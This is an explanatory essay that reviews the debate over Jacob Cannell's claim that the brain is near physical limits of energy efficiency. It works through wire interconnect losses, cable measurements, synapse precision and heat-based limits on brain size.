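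The width of the wire does not appear in the formula, and Byrnes mentioned that it affects only the timing. Very thin wires are much slower. A copper core 1 nanometre thick and 1 millimetre long would need roughly half a microsecond to charge, which is hundreds of cycles of a modern chip. At 100 nanometres thick, it would need about 50 trillionths of a second and use the same energy per bit.

Cannell defended the tiles by imagining the wire cut in half. He argued that a wire must deliver about 1 electronvolt at its far end for the receiver to get a reliable bit. The first half is also a wire, and it must deliver a reliable bit to the second half, so the two halves together need 2 electronvolts. Halving the pieces again raises the total to 4 electronvolts, and so on until the pieces are the size of an electron.

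Byrnes replied that the halves change voltage together. Suppose the wire is 100 micrometres long and its voltage takes a tenth of a nanosecond to rise. An electrical signal travels at a good fraction of the speed of light and crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time. A graph of voltage against position would therefore show a level line moving upwards, with no step travelling along it. Landauer's limit applies only where states that might have differed must end up the same. Neighbouring pieces of the wire never differ, so there is nothing to erase. Byrnes compared Cannell's method to treating every atom in the plate of a memory capacitor as a separate bit, then counting the energy of a billion copies whenever the capacitor changes.

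That seems to me​ decisive for metal wires.

A nerve fibre rebuilds the impulse as it goes instead of simply conducting it, so Cannell had some reason to think that the tile model suits it better. But the stretches that rebuild the signal are much longer than a nanometre. In a fibre with myelin, the impulse jumps between gaps about a millimetre apart. Using 1 electronvolt at every gap would total a millionth of Cannell's minimum.

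### Why chips use so much more than they need

If a wire can work at 10 millivolts, engineers must have some reason for running chips at fifty or a hundred times that. Byrnes gives the reason in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*: the transistors need it. A transistor switches off by raising an energy barrier in front of the electrons. Heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross anyway, and at room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts to cut that leak by a factor of ten. To switch off properly, a transistor needs roughly

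20kT/q ≈ 500 millivolts,

where q is the charge of one electron. A wire only has to carry a voltage that stands out from its own electrical noise. With the same safety factor of 20, that takes

20√(kTZf) ≈ 0.7 millivolts,

where f is the range of frequencies in use, about 3 gigahertz, and Z is the wire's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a signal travelling along it, usually 50 to 100 ohms.

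Chip designers use the transistor's voltage for both the transistors and the wires, which is by far the simplest option. But the wires then run at about 700 times the voltage they need, and because the energy loss scales with the square of the voltage, they lose about half a million times more energy than necessary. Byrnes rounds this to six orders of magnitude.

He lists several ways to close the gap. Some keep ordinary transistors and put a tiny voltage converter in front of each one, so that the wires can run at about a millivolt:

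- **Piezoelectric stacks.** Two blocks of different sizes sit in a stiff box. A small voltage makes one block change shape, which squeezes the other and produces a larger voltage. A group at IBM worked on this and seems to have dropped it.
- **Ferroelectric layers.** In certain arrangements these materials behave like a capacitor with negative capacitance, and amplify the voltage.

Others replace the transistor with a switch that responds to a lower voltage:

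- **Mechanical relays.** A microscopic lever physically opens and closes the contact. The lever can carry a charge of 10 or 1,000 electrons, so a small voltage moves it reliably. Levers tend to stick and wear out.
- **Tunnelling transistors.** The voltage controls whether electrons can tunnel through a barrier, instead of how many climb over it. Byrnes was less sure that these would work even in theory.
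- **Magnetic switches.** A current flips a small magnet, which changes the resistance of a connection. The known versions don't differ enough between on and off.

Byrnes had heard about most of these at a small conference in Berkeley in 2013, where none seemed ready for use, and ten years later he was "not particularly holding" his breath. He claimed that no law of physics forbids them. As evidence that other experts agree, he cited the $50 million that the US National Science Foundation had given Yablonovitch's research centre over ten years to pursue the idea. Cannell predicted that each approach would either fail or rely on some reversible mechanism, with the usual penalties in size or speed. That prediction is hard to test, since he could class almost any wire that beat his figure as reversible.

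### Where the agreement comes from

A commenter in the prize thread took a position between the two. They had been suspicious of the tile model from the start because it seemed unphysical, but they thought its match with real wires was "too good to be a coincidence". They suggested that some other length of about a nanometre might explain the match, or that the units could hardly have come out any other way. They wanted someone to explain why real wires use about as much energy as Cannell's formula gives, even though theory allows far less.

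Byrnes's mismatch between transistors and wires largely explains the measured energies. He assumed a voltage of 500 millivolts and a capacitance of ten times ε₀ per metre of wire, for which ½CV² gives 11 femtojoules per millimetre. His first estimate had left out the factor of ten. Another commenter corrected it with measurements from one of Intel's manufacturing processes, which gave at least 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre, or about 17 times ε₀. With that capacitance, the formula gives 19 femtojoules per millimetre at 500 millivolts and 75 at 1 volt, so it fits the measured range as well as the tile model does.

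The same coincidence had come up a year earlier in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*. A commenter who found the tile model "so non-physical" estimated the capacitance of a typical wire and used it to calculate an energy of 70 femtojoules per millimetre at 1 volt. Cannell, delighted, worked backwards from one electron per volt per 1.23 nanometres to a capacitance of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, the same as the commenter's value. He put the chance that the match was meaningless at "essentially epsilon".

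The numbers match because Intel's wire, when charged to 1 volt, holds about one extra electron per nanometre of its length. Cannell's model, with one electron at 1 volt in each tile, therefore describes the charge on a chip wire fairly well, provided the wire is at 1 volt. At 10 millivolts the wire holds one extra electron per 100 nanometres, and each has a hundredth of the energy. The commenter had made this point at the time, saying that real losses are proportional to the square of the voltage and don't depend on Landauer's limit. At 100 millivolts the commenter's wire would use 0.7 femtojoules per millimetre, while Cannell's model still gives 10.

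Cannell also relied on published papers. He took the tiles from Cavin and Zhirnov, and asked Byrnes several times whether he thought their papers were wrong. spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, replied that the papers were fine but didn't mean what Cannell thought. A commenter on Byrnes's post explained what they contain. Cavin and Zhirnov were modelling the densest possible processor, in which switches and the links between them are all about the size of a tile. Each switch has to pass its output to around four others, so its bit needs copying. If a link has only one electron, it is spread over the link's whole length and may not be found at any particular input. Cavin and Zhirnov calculated how many electrons were needed for a better than even chance of finding one at every input. The energy required was about that of one switch per tile of link, and they used this as a convenient approximation.

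So the energy is needed for making copies rather than for covering distance, and the number of tiles happens to rise with the number of copies. For long wires, according to the same commenter, Cavin and Zhirnov use the capacitor formula, as Byrnes does.

### The argument over cables

Long cables offered a cleaner test, because even a small energy use per nanometre adds up over many metres. The first figure came from a sceptical commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, whom Cannell later identified as Kwa. Kwa noted that Ethernet over copper carries 10 billion bits a second for 100 metres and takes 2 to 5 watts at each end. At 5 watts, that is 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 5 femtojoules per millimetre, which is half of Cannell's lower figure. Kwa asked what explained this. By the time of the prize thread, Cannell was citing the number as support for his own position. He argued that it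 was only about twice the Landauer limit per nanometre, and that Ethernet could get that low only because it has whole chips at each end to correct errors. He said he would change his mind at once if anyone found an ordinary room-temperature wire that used clearly less than 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre.

Byrnes proposed an experiment that nobody in the thread reported trying. It would send 40 billion bits a second through 30 metres of Ethernet cable, coiled inside an insulated box, and measure the heat. Cannell's threshold implies at least 2.4 watts, enough to notice without special equipment. Byrnes expected less than 0.05 watts because he thought the transmitter put no more power than that into the cable, though he warned that he might be misreading the Ethernet specifications. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* supports his arithmetic. A 1-volt signal delivers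 10 milliwatts to a typical 100-ohm pair of wires, which makes 40 milliwatts for the cable's four pairs. A cable can't give off more heat than the power that goes into it, so the threshold looks too high by a factor of about fifty.

Cannell replied with the power ratings of commercial cables. One cable used 0.5 watts to carry 40 billion bits a second over 15 metres. He rounded this to 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre and took it as confirmation, but that figure is less than half his own threshold. The ratings also include the electronics in the plugs, as spxtr pointed out, so the wire itself must use less.

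DaemonicSigil tried to derive the minimum from information theory. The least energy that can carry a bit through thermal noise is kT ln 2, the same as the Landauer limit, and a perfect cable would need only that much at any length. Real cables weaken the signal, typically by a factor of ten over 100 feet at 1 gigahertz. DaemonicSigil estimated that even with an inefficient amplifier after every such stretch, sending a bit would take about 1 kT per foot. Cannell's figure was 1 kT or more per nanometre, which is at least about 300 million times higher.

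spxtr then did the sum for a cable that anyone can buy. It loses 10.9 decibels over 100 metres at 5 gigahertz, which means that about 8 percent of the power gets through. The steps, with a small slip in the decibels corrected, are as follows:

1. Put in 1 watt. About 81 milliwatts come out at the far end and the other 919 turn into heat.
2. Thermal noise over a 5-gigahertz band is kT × 5 × 10⁹ per second, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts for a cable at nearly 100 °C, the hottest it is rated for.
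3. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information a noisy channel can carry: the bandwidth times log₂(1 + signal/noise). Here that is about 160 billion bits a second.
4. Divide the heat by the number of bits and by the length. The result is 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (spxtr had 0.05).

That is about 170 times below Cannell's lower figure of 10. A hundred times more noise would raise it only to 0.07, because the noise is inside a logarithm. Step 3 assumes perfect coding, which no real equipment achieves, but the result would still be below Cannell's figure if the coding were much less efficient.

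Less power makes the cable more efficient still, since the heat falls in proportion to the power and the bit rate falls more slowly. Another commenter, who found the calculation "fairly convincing", took it to the limit of vanishing power. If a fraction t of the power gets through, the heat per bit tends to

(1/t − 1) × kT ln 2.

For this cable, the limit is about 11 times kT ln 2, or a quarter of an electronvolt, for the full 100 metres. Cannell's reliable wire uses four times as much in the first nanometre. Nobody could operate a cable at this limit, because the bits would arrive infinitely slowly, but it rules out any fixed minimum energy per nanometre.

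### Cannell's fallback positions

After the user bhauth pointed out that electrons in copper travel about 40 nanometres between collisions, a distance called the mean free path, Cannell proposed this as the natural tile length for thicker wires. The change brought his figure down to roughly the power ratings of commercial cables. But by then the model allowed a tile's energy to be anything from the Landauer limit to 1 electronvolt, and its length anything from 1 to 40 nanometres, so the prediction could vary by a factor of about 2,000. Byrnes also doubted that the mean free path could matter at all. Two metals can have the same resistance even if electrons travel much further between collisions in one than in the other, and no ordinary electrical measurement would tell the wires apart.

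He also tried to derive the cable losses from the motion of the electrons, which lose energy in collisions and must be sped up again by the signal. That gave about 10⁻²³ joules per bit per nanometre. To reach the observed 10⁻²¹, he guessed that other effects increased the loss a hundredfold. DaemonicSigil replied that engineers' measurements of how much a cable weakens a signal already include all such effects.

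Cannell's best defence was that coaxial cables are too bulky for chips. He classed them with optical links because a signal in a coaxial cable is an electromagnetic wave, like light in an optical fibre. The cable in spxtr's example is about an inch thick, and DaemonicSigil agreed that the calculation didn't apply to chips. At 1 gigahertz a wave is about a foot long, far longer than any wire on a chip, so a chip can't send a short pulse down a wire and must charge the whole wire for each change. That takes ½CV² of energy, which Byrnes's toy cable shows can still be tiny if the voltage is low.

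In his reply to Byrnes's post, Cannell called his own use of the word "fundamental" regrettable. He had meant only that there is a trade-off, in which a wire can use much less energy per bit if it is larger or slower. He still thought it significant that evolution and human engineers had arrived at similar energies with completely different materials. By his figures, the thinnest nerve fibres use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and fibres with myelin about 5, much like chip wires and cables. He took this as evidence of a boundary that neither could cross.

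The capacitor formula, ½CV², gives a more ordinary explanation for why nerve fibres and chip wires use roughly similar amounts of energy. Nerve membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, and an impulse changes its voltage by about 100 millivolts. For a bare fibre 1 micrometre thick, the formula gives 160 femtojoules per millimetre. Because the membrane is so thin, its capacitance is about 200 times that of a chip wire of the same length, but its voltage is only a fifth to a tenth of the chip's. Energy depends on the square of the voltage, so the two differences roughly cancel.

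A chip wire run at the nerve's 100 millivolts would combine the advantages of both. It would use about 0.75 femtojoules per millimetre, 200 times less than the bare fibre and 7 times less than Merkle's figure for myelin. At 100 nanometres thick, it would be thinner than most nerve fibres and still carry a signal 10 centimetres in a few microseconds, compared with a millisecond for the fastest nerves. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* had reached a similar result by imagining a myelinated fibre with a copper core, which would use 12.5 times less energy. Cannell replied that changing the material was irrelevant because the brain's wiring was already near the Landauer limit, but this assumes the point in dispute.

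Cells can't lay copper wires, and the comparison leaves out the switches at each end. With today's transistors, the wire would have to run at 500 millivolts and would use 19 femtojoules per millimetre, less than a bare fibre but more than one with myelin. Cannell's figure is therefore a fair description only of the wires that chips and brains have now. His 1 watt for the brain's wiring is about right for the kind of fibres the brain uses, but it isn't a minimum, because copper at 100 millivolts could carry the same traffic over the same distance on less than 10 milliwatts.

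Cannell and Byrnes hardly disagreed about the near future of chips. Cannell expected almost no further improvement in the energy efficiency of wires. Byrnes thought a millionfold improvement was physically possible but had no idea whether anyone would achieve it before AGI arrived.

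## Do synapses need all the molecules they use?

The brain also spends energy at its synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. When an impulse, or spike, arrives at a synapse, the sending cell can release a packet of neurotransmitter molecules. These cross a gap and open channels in the receiving cell, letting ions (electrically charged atoms) flow in. Pumping the ions back out and collecting the molecules takes energy. This looked obviously wasteful to Yudkowsky. Cannell argued that a synapse does far more computing than a simple switch, and uses about as much energy as that computing requires.

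### Where "half a million" came from

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky compared the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel molecule ATP. He wrote that the enzyme may be close to 100 percent efficient, but that it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Brains are much newer and have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again. He wrote that this pumping makes the brain about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit.

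He gave no calculation, but an older remark of his suggests one. In 2008 he had written that neurons give off around a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as the minimum for a one-bit operation. A synaptic operation is whatever one synapse does when a spike arrives. So he was probably dividing the energy of one such operation by the Landauer limit for a single bit. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits*, an essay on the brain's computing power, arrives at about 10¹⁶ synaptic operations a second by counting synapses. With the 20 watts that Yudkowsky gives for the brain,

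20 watts ÷ 10¹⁶ per second = 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules,

which is about 670,000 times the Landauer limit at body temperature. This is only a reconstruction, but it comes close to his figure.

In the 2008 remark, he wrote that it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster without using reversible or quantum computing. This supports Cannell's view that the later passage was about ordinary, irreversible machines.

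The comparison is fair only if a synaptic operation is worth about one bit. Cannell denied this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, writing that Yudkowsky didn't seem to understand that synapses need orders of magnitude more energy than binary switches.

### Counting the brain's operations

Cannell's model of a synapse comes from deep learning. Each connection in an artificial neural network has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The computer multiplies the incoming signal by the weight and adds the result to a running total, a step called multiply-accumulate. *Brain Efficiency* treats each synaptic operation as one multiplication of this kind, or at most a few. The multiplication is analog, meaning that a physical quantity, such as electric charge, represents the number directly.

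Cannell estimates that a synapse operates about once every two seconds. With about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain would perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and he allows for up to 10¹⁵.

Other estimates vary a good deal. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, puts the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ and the average firing rate at 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Multiplying these gives between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ signals a second, which covers much of Cannell's range but extends well below it. Merkle also divided 10 watts by the energy an impulse uses for each jump along a nerve fibre. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, this gave him 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second, which he took to be about the number of synaptic operations.

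*Brain limits* gives a lower estimate based on useful work. Merkle estimated that the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, performs about 10¹⁰ analog additions a second. The brain is 100 to 10,000 times larger, so by this method it should perform 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina in the same way. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec defends a figure of 10¹³ by saying that the retina doesn't appear to do one arithmetic operation for every spike at every synapse.

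An Open Philanthropy researcher consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods, and judged that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second were more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. So Cannell's count is reasonable. But he prefers its upper end partly because synapses would then use about as much energy as the wiring, and he thinks computing that uses less than the wiring adds little to the brain's energy use. This reasoning assumes that the brain is efficient, so it can't also be evidence of its efficiency.

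### How precise is a synapse?

Cannell estimates the energy of each multiplication from its precision. Suppose a synapse represents a number by how many of N charge carriers cross a membrane. With perfect carriers it could represent about N different values, or log₂ N bits. But each carrier has some chance α of going astray, so the total fluctuates, and small differences disappear in the noise. Subtracting the entropy of that noise leaves

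bits ≈ log₂ N − ½ log₂[2πe α(1 − α)N].

For α Cannell uses 0.06, the error rate for a single charge at the brain's working voltage of about 70 millivolts. The factor in front of N then comes to 0.96. Rounding it to 1 gives

bits ≈ ½ log₂ N, or N ≈ 4^bits.

Each extra bit of precision requires four times as many carriers. For 8 bits, the formula gives 65,536 carriers, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. He assigns 0.1 electronvolts of energy to each carrier. The table uses the unrounded counts.

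| Precision | Distinguishable values | Carriers | Power at 10¹⁴ operations a second | Power at 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 65,536 | 0.1 watts | 1 watt |
| 5 bits | 32 | 1,024 | 0.0016 watts | 0.016 watts |
| 4 bits | 16 | 256 | 0.0004 watts | 0.004 watts |

The first row is Cannell's result, and the only one that puts the synapses' power anywhere near the brain's actual power. He wrote that the estimate left some room for uncertainty but not for many orders of magnitude. But using 5 bits instead of 8 lowers the estimate by a factor of 64.

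Cannell gives three reasons for choosing 8 bits. Artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn, measurements of synapses in the hippocampus suggest about 5, and 8 is roughly where digital multipliers start to outperform analog ones. The first two reasons support 5 bits at least as well as 8, and the third concerns engineered hardware rather than synapses. Cannell has a good reply to part of this. Synapses vary in size, and because energy rises so steeply with precision, a few large ones can account for most of the total. But if one synapse in ten worked at 8 bits and the rest at 5, the average energy per synapse would still be about a ninth of his figure.

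The hippocampal studies measured the size of synapses. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues compared pairs of synapses in rat brain tissue that one nerve fibre had made on the same branch of the same cell. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals throughout their lives, so any difference between them shows how loosely the brain controls size. The pairs matched closely enough for about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. A 2024 analysis by Mohammad Samavat and colleagues gave 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

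These results show how precisely a synapse can store a weight. A single spike transmits that weight much less precisely, because at many synapses in the brain most spikes release no packet. The receiving cell has to average over many spikes, or many synapses, to distinguish one stored strength from the next.

### Does the multiplication have to be analog?

DaemonicSigil accepted the 8 bits for the sake of argument and questioned the method of multiplying. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* puts the energy of Cannell's analog multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts. A digital computer could multiply two 8-bit numbers and then erase both, a total of 16 bits. At 0.02 electronvolts per bit, the minimum energy is at most 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less. Even if the brain needs the noise, that would not raise the minimum, because taking in a random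 bit from warm surroundings yields a little energy.

Cannell called this "nonsense" because it ignored his energy per bit and the design of any real multiplier. He has a point about the design, because the 0.32 electronvolts cover only the inputs. The machine would therefore have to clear all its intermediate results reversibly, and he had excluded reversible machines.

An ordinary multiplier gives a fairer comparison. A textbook design for 8-bit numbers has about 320 logic gates. If each erases about one bit, the total is 6 electronvolts at the Landauer limit and 320 at Cannell's 1 electronvolt per bit. In the comments, Cannell allows a further factor of ten for wiring, which would raise the higher figure to 3,200, about half of his analog estimate. His estimate is therefore reasonable if one accepts his energies for bits and wires. With energies closer to what thermodynamics requires, conventional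 digital logic could do the same multiplication with a hundredth of the energy or less.

### Yudkowsky's sanity check

In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky said he had skimmed *Brain Efficiency* without checking the numbers. About 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules transmit each spike across a synapse, and the cells have to pump them back. Thousands of ions also cross the membrane as the impulse travels on, which the cells have to pump back too. Each of these steps is irreversible. He could not see how such a system could be within even three orders of magnitude of maximum efficiency, and he had found nothing in the post that addressed the problem.

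Cannell replied that the analysis should start with what a synapse does. In his account, when a spike arrives, the synapse reads a stored weight, multiplies the signal by it at low precision, and writes back a slightly changed weight. It also has to amplify the signal so it can travel further. An analog multiplier needs many charge carriers for its signal to rise above the noise, much as a digital one needs many charges spread over its transistors and wires.

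Yudkowsky answered that this did not explain how thousands of irreversible movements per spike could be within one order of magnitude of the limit. Cannell said that it depended on what the synapse did. He agreed that a synapse that only computed a one-bit AND would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude, but he thought it easy to show that synapses did much more. Yudkowsky complained that these answers did not explain why the "10,000-fold redundancy" was necessary.

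Someone asked whether Cannell meant that the exact amount of neurotransmitter mattered, so that each additional ion did about one bit of useful work. He didn't answer directly, but listed what he thought a synapse needs at a minimum: storage for the weight, sometimes a way to decode the timing of spikes, a multiplier, and a way to update the weight. He said that building all this from the smallest possible digital parts would take at least 100,000 units of 1 electronvolt.

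In the same reply he explained that most of the precision is needed for learning. A stored weight needs about 8 bits because it has to accumulate many small, noisy corrections, whereas a network can run on 4 bits or slightly fewer. This weakens his energy estimate, because a synapse can store a precise weight in its size, as the hippocampal measurements suggest, without moving a precise amount of charge at every spike. His formula gives 256 carriers for a 4-bit signal, compared with 65,536 for an 8-bit one.

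A chip engineer in the thread had made the related argument that if the lower bits of each synaptic operation are noise, a digital system with slightly more precision and fewer redundant synapses might do much better than a brain on the same power. Cannell pointed out that the AI industry was moving towards low precision, from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and probably 4. That is a fair defence of the brain's low precision, but it is also another reason to doubt that every spike needs 8 bits.

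Yudkowsky also objected that the same calculations put modern GPUs close to the brain's efficiency, and so close to the limit of what is possible. He thought this absurd, since one report claimed a hundredfold saving from replacing digital multiplication with simple analog hardware. Cannell said he had not claimed this about GPUs. He estimated that to match the brain at 10¹⁴ operations a second, a GPU would need about a kilowatt just to fetch weights from memory, roughly 100 times the brain's power. The hundredfold saving sounded about right to him. Yudkowsky replied that in that case he had "straightforwardly misunderstood that part". *Brain Efficiency* was partly responsible for the mistake, because it cites GPUs being within one or two orders of magnitude of their own limits as evidence that brains are similarly close to theirs.

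The admission concerned only the GPUs. When a further comment called the figure of 100,000 carriers "utterly wack", Cannell conceded that he was not certain that synapses multiply almost as efficiently as physics allows. His belief was "more that the brain and its synaptic elements are reasonably efficient", given the other demands on them.

### What the molecules and ions are for

The neurotransmitter molecules Yudkowsky first asked about account for little of the energy a synapse uses, which is a better answer to his question than the one he got. In David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's 2001 energy budget for the rodent brain, each packet of neurotransmitter uses about 160,000 molecules of ATP. Recycling the neurotransmitter takes only about 11,000 of these, while pumping ions back out of the receiving cell takes about 140,000.

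One ATP supplies roughly half an electronvolt, so a packet uses about 80,000 electronvolts. That is 12 times Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication and 800 times his minimum for a 5-bit one.

Cannell noticed that about 100,000 ions enter the receiving cell in a typical transmission, and took the match with his formula as support for it. But the formula assumes that the carriers move independently, whereas ions enter in groups through channels. A typical channel lets in about 4,000 ions during the millisecond or so that it stays open, so about 25 channels let in all 100,000, and most of the randomness lies in how many channels open. With N = 25, the formula gives 2.3 bits. The packets add to the randomness, since the sending cell releases either a whole packet or none.

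The ions are also needed to change the voltage of the receiving cell. A nerve cell's large membrane stores charge, so if its capacitance is a typical 100 picofarads, raising its voltage by a tenth of a millivolt takes about 60,000 ions. Cannell mentioned this amplification in his first reply, and it explains the size of the current without relying on 8-bit arithmetic. A smaller cell, or a wire with less capacitance, would need fewer ions for the same signal.

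Evolution seems to have set the current well for the cells that brains have. Julia Harris, Attwell and colleagues tested this in 2015 on slices of brain tissue, at the synapse that relays signals from the eye towards the cortex. They increased or decreased the current into the receiving cell and measured how much information got through. A current above the natural size carried more information, but the natural size carried the most information per unit of energy. This is good evidence, for at least this one kind of synapse, for Cannell's claim that synapses strike an efficient compromise. The experiment can't show that a different kind of device would need as much energy.

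### Modelling a synapse and thinking with it

Another critic in the prize thread granted that an 8-bit analog multiplication takes far more energy than erasing a bit, but argued that Cannell had confused the computing needed to model a synapse with the computing a synapse performs. Even if simulating the particles of a gas in real time took at least 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, it would not follow that the gas itself performs that many. The commenter thought Cannell had shown, at most, that nobody could simulate a brain synapse by synapse on much less than 10 watts, which leaves open whether human thinking needs all that activity.

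Yudkowsky had drawn a similar distinction in 2021. He could imagine that copying a particular person's mind into a computer would require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters in detail. But he found it far-fetched that general intelligence would need every one of those flows, with no way to simplify the design.

The commenter also pointed out that a processor rated at a million multiplications a second can multiply any million pairs of numbers in that time, but nobody can give a brain 10¹⁵ multiplications and get the answers back. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* makes much the same reservation about its own count of signals, since a computer can represent many different networks and nobody knows how to use the brain so flexibly. It suggests reading the count as the least communication a computer would need to simulate the brain's connections and firing.

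Cannell answered that the same complaint would apply to a student's first experiment on a GPU. The student's network probably has many neurons it doesn't need, and most of the chip's work is multiplying by numbers near zero. People still rate the chip by the operations it can perform. He said that how well anyone uses those operations is a question about software. He added that any claim about computing, whether for a GPU or a brain, depends on matching physical events to logical steps. In his view, neuroscience and deep learning both support matching synapses to multiplications. He also thought that brains' ability to rewire themselves made up for their not being programmable like a chip.

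This is a reasonable way to rate hardware, and it answers the gas analogy fairly well, since synapses process signals about the world and gas particles don't. But the commenter pointed out that *Brain Efficiency* leaves software aside, so it can't support conclusions about how much of the activity intelligence needs. Engineers can often remove many connections from a trained network with little change in what it does, and the commenter expected the same of brains. Cannell accepted that one could doubt how well the brain uses its synapses, but he thought the success of deep learning, which he credited largely to copying the brain, had shifted the burden of proof to the doubters.

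### One brain, four measurements

Cannell and Yudkowsky could disagree by several orders of magnitude without disputing how much power the brain uses. Take Cannell's 10 watts and his upper figure of 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. Each operation then uses

10 watts ÷ 10¹⁵ per second = 10⁻¹⁴ joules.

How efficient that is depends on the least energy that could have done the same job.

| What one synaptic operation counts as | Least energy (joules) | How many times more the brain uses |
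|---|---|---|
| An 8-bit analog multiplication, by Cannell's formula | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 |
| A 5-bit analog multiplication, by the same formula | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 600 |
| An 8-bit digital multiplication, by DaemonicSigil's minimum | 5.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 200,000 |
| Erasing one bit | 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.4 million |

At 10¹⁴ operations a second, every number in the last column would be ten times higher. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million corresponds to the bottom row, but it is lower than the value there because it is based on 10¹⁶ operations a second, which leaves less energy for each operation. Cannell's claim of "within an order of magnitude" holds only if we use the top row and the upper count, or include the watt he adds for wiring.

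The bottom row understates the brain's efficiency, because a synapse probably does more than erase one bit. The top row overstates it, because the measurements suggest that a synapse stores about 5 bits and sends fewer in each transmission. By Cannell's own formula, the synapses are hundreds or thousands of times above the minimum.

The gap is larger still for a whole neuron. In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that computing uses only about 0.1 watts in the human cortex, and communication 35 times as much. Even so, they found that a neuron's computing is about 10⁸ times less efficient than the best possible.

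## Could a brain-like computer be smaller, cooler or faster?

Cannell concludes that the brain is near the limit of energy efficiency, but only for a machine of its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and spend less energy on signals, so he has to explain why brains aren't smaller. In *Brain Efficiency*, he attributes this to heat. He explains the brain's slowness in much the same way, since a faster brain would use more power and so produce more heat.

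### How far could a brain shrink?

Cannell first estimates the smallest volume the brain's parts could occupy. He has already put an 8-bit synapse at about 100,000 charge carriers, and he allows one molecule of one cubic nanometre for each carrier. If one synapse in ten is that large, the synapses together take up about 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres. A billion metres of wire one nanometre thick adds about as much again. The brain's actual volume is 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 10²⁴ cubic nanometres. This is roughly a million times the minimum, so the brain could in principle be 100 times narrower. Cannell thinks 10 times narrower, about the size of a hazelnut, is more realistic, partly because fast long-distance wires have to be thick.

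To find out how hot the hazelnut would get, he uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature at which a surface radiates away all the power supplied to it:

T = (P/σA)^¼,

where P is the power, A is the surface area and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Cannell spreads 10 watts over 0.01 square metres. That is 1,000 watts per square metre, about the strength of full sunlight, and he concludes that without active cooling the brain would boil its own blood. (The formula gives 91 °C, slightly short of boiling.) Shrinking the brain tenfold at the same power cuts its surface to a hundredth and multiplies the temperature by 100^¼, or 3.16, which takes it to about 1,180 kelvin.

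But 0.01 square metres is too small. It is the area of one face of a 10-centimetre cube, which may be where it came from. A sphere of 1,000 cubic centimetres has a surface of 0.048 square metres, and the temperatures fall accordingly:

| Reduction in width | Cannell's temperature (kelvin) | With the sphere's surface (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 373 | 246 |
| 10 times | 1,180 | 777 |
| 100 times | 3,750 | 2,460 |

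An uncooled brain in empty space would settle at 246 kelvin, or −27 °C, and freeze. In a room at 20 °C, where the walls radiate heat back, it would settle at about 51 °C. By the corrected calculation, the brain could shrink to slightly under half its width before it became as hot as Cannell thought it already was. A brain the size of a hazelnut would still be far too hot for living tissue, so the correction lowers Cannell's starting temperature but doesn't change the trend that smaller brains run hotter.

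One reader asked whether shorter wires would also reduce power use. Cannell replied that synapses use about as much power as the wiring, so the total wouldn't fall much. Even if the wiring used all the power, making the computer a tenth as wide would multiply its temperature by 1.78.

### Wentworth's objection

Brains and chips lose little heat by radiation. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* asked in 2022 why it included the law, and Cannell answered that it only indicated the temperature without active cooling. He added that for the brain this was "not a serious cooling challenge", which seems inconsistent with the claim that cooling sets the brain's size. Another commenter pointed out that a small computer can send its heat to a large surface elsewhere. Cannell agreed that humans already do this, since blood carries heat from the brain to sweating skin all over the body, and he thought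 it might gain an order of magnitude.

John Wentworth made the objection at length in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, where he wrote that the argument about heat "basically just fails". Brains lose heat through contact with cooler blood, and chips through contact with a cooler metal heatsink and moving air. The relevant law is therefore the law of conduction, in which the heat crossing each unit of area is proportional to the temperature gradient (the change in temperature per unit of distance).

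He combined this with two of Cannell's own premises. Wiring power is proportional to the length of the wires, and so to the radius R of the computer. It is also proportional to the computer's temperature T_S, because the Landauer limit is. Dividing the power by the surface area and setting the result equal to the heat that conduction removes gives

C₁T_S R/R² = C₂(T_S − T_E)/R,

where T_E is the temperature of the surroundings and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Both sides are proportional to 1/R, so the radius cancels. If the computer is half as wide, it uses half the power and has a quarter of the surface, so twice as much heat must cross each square centimetre. But the heat also has half as far to go, which makes the gradient twice as steep. The temperature stays the same, and Wentworth concluded that shrinking is "plausibly free" as far as heat is concerned.

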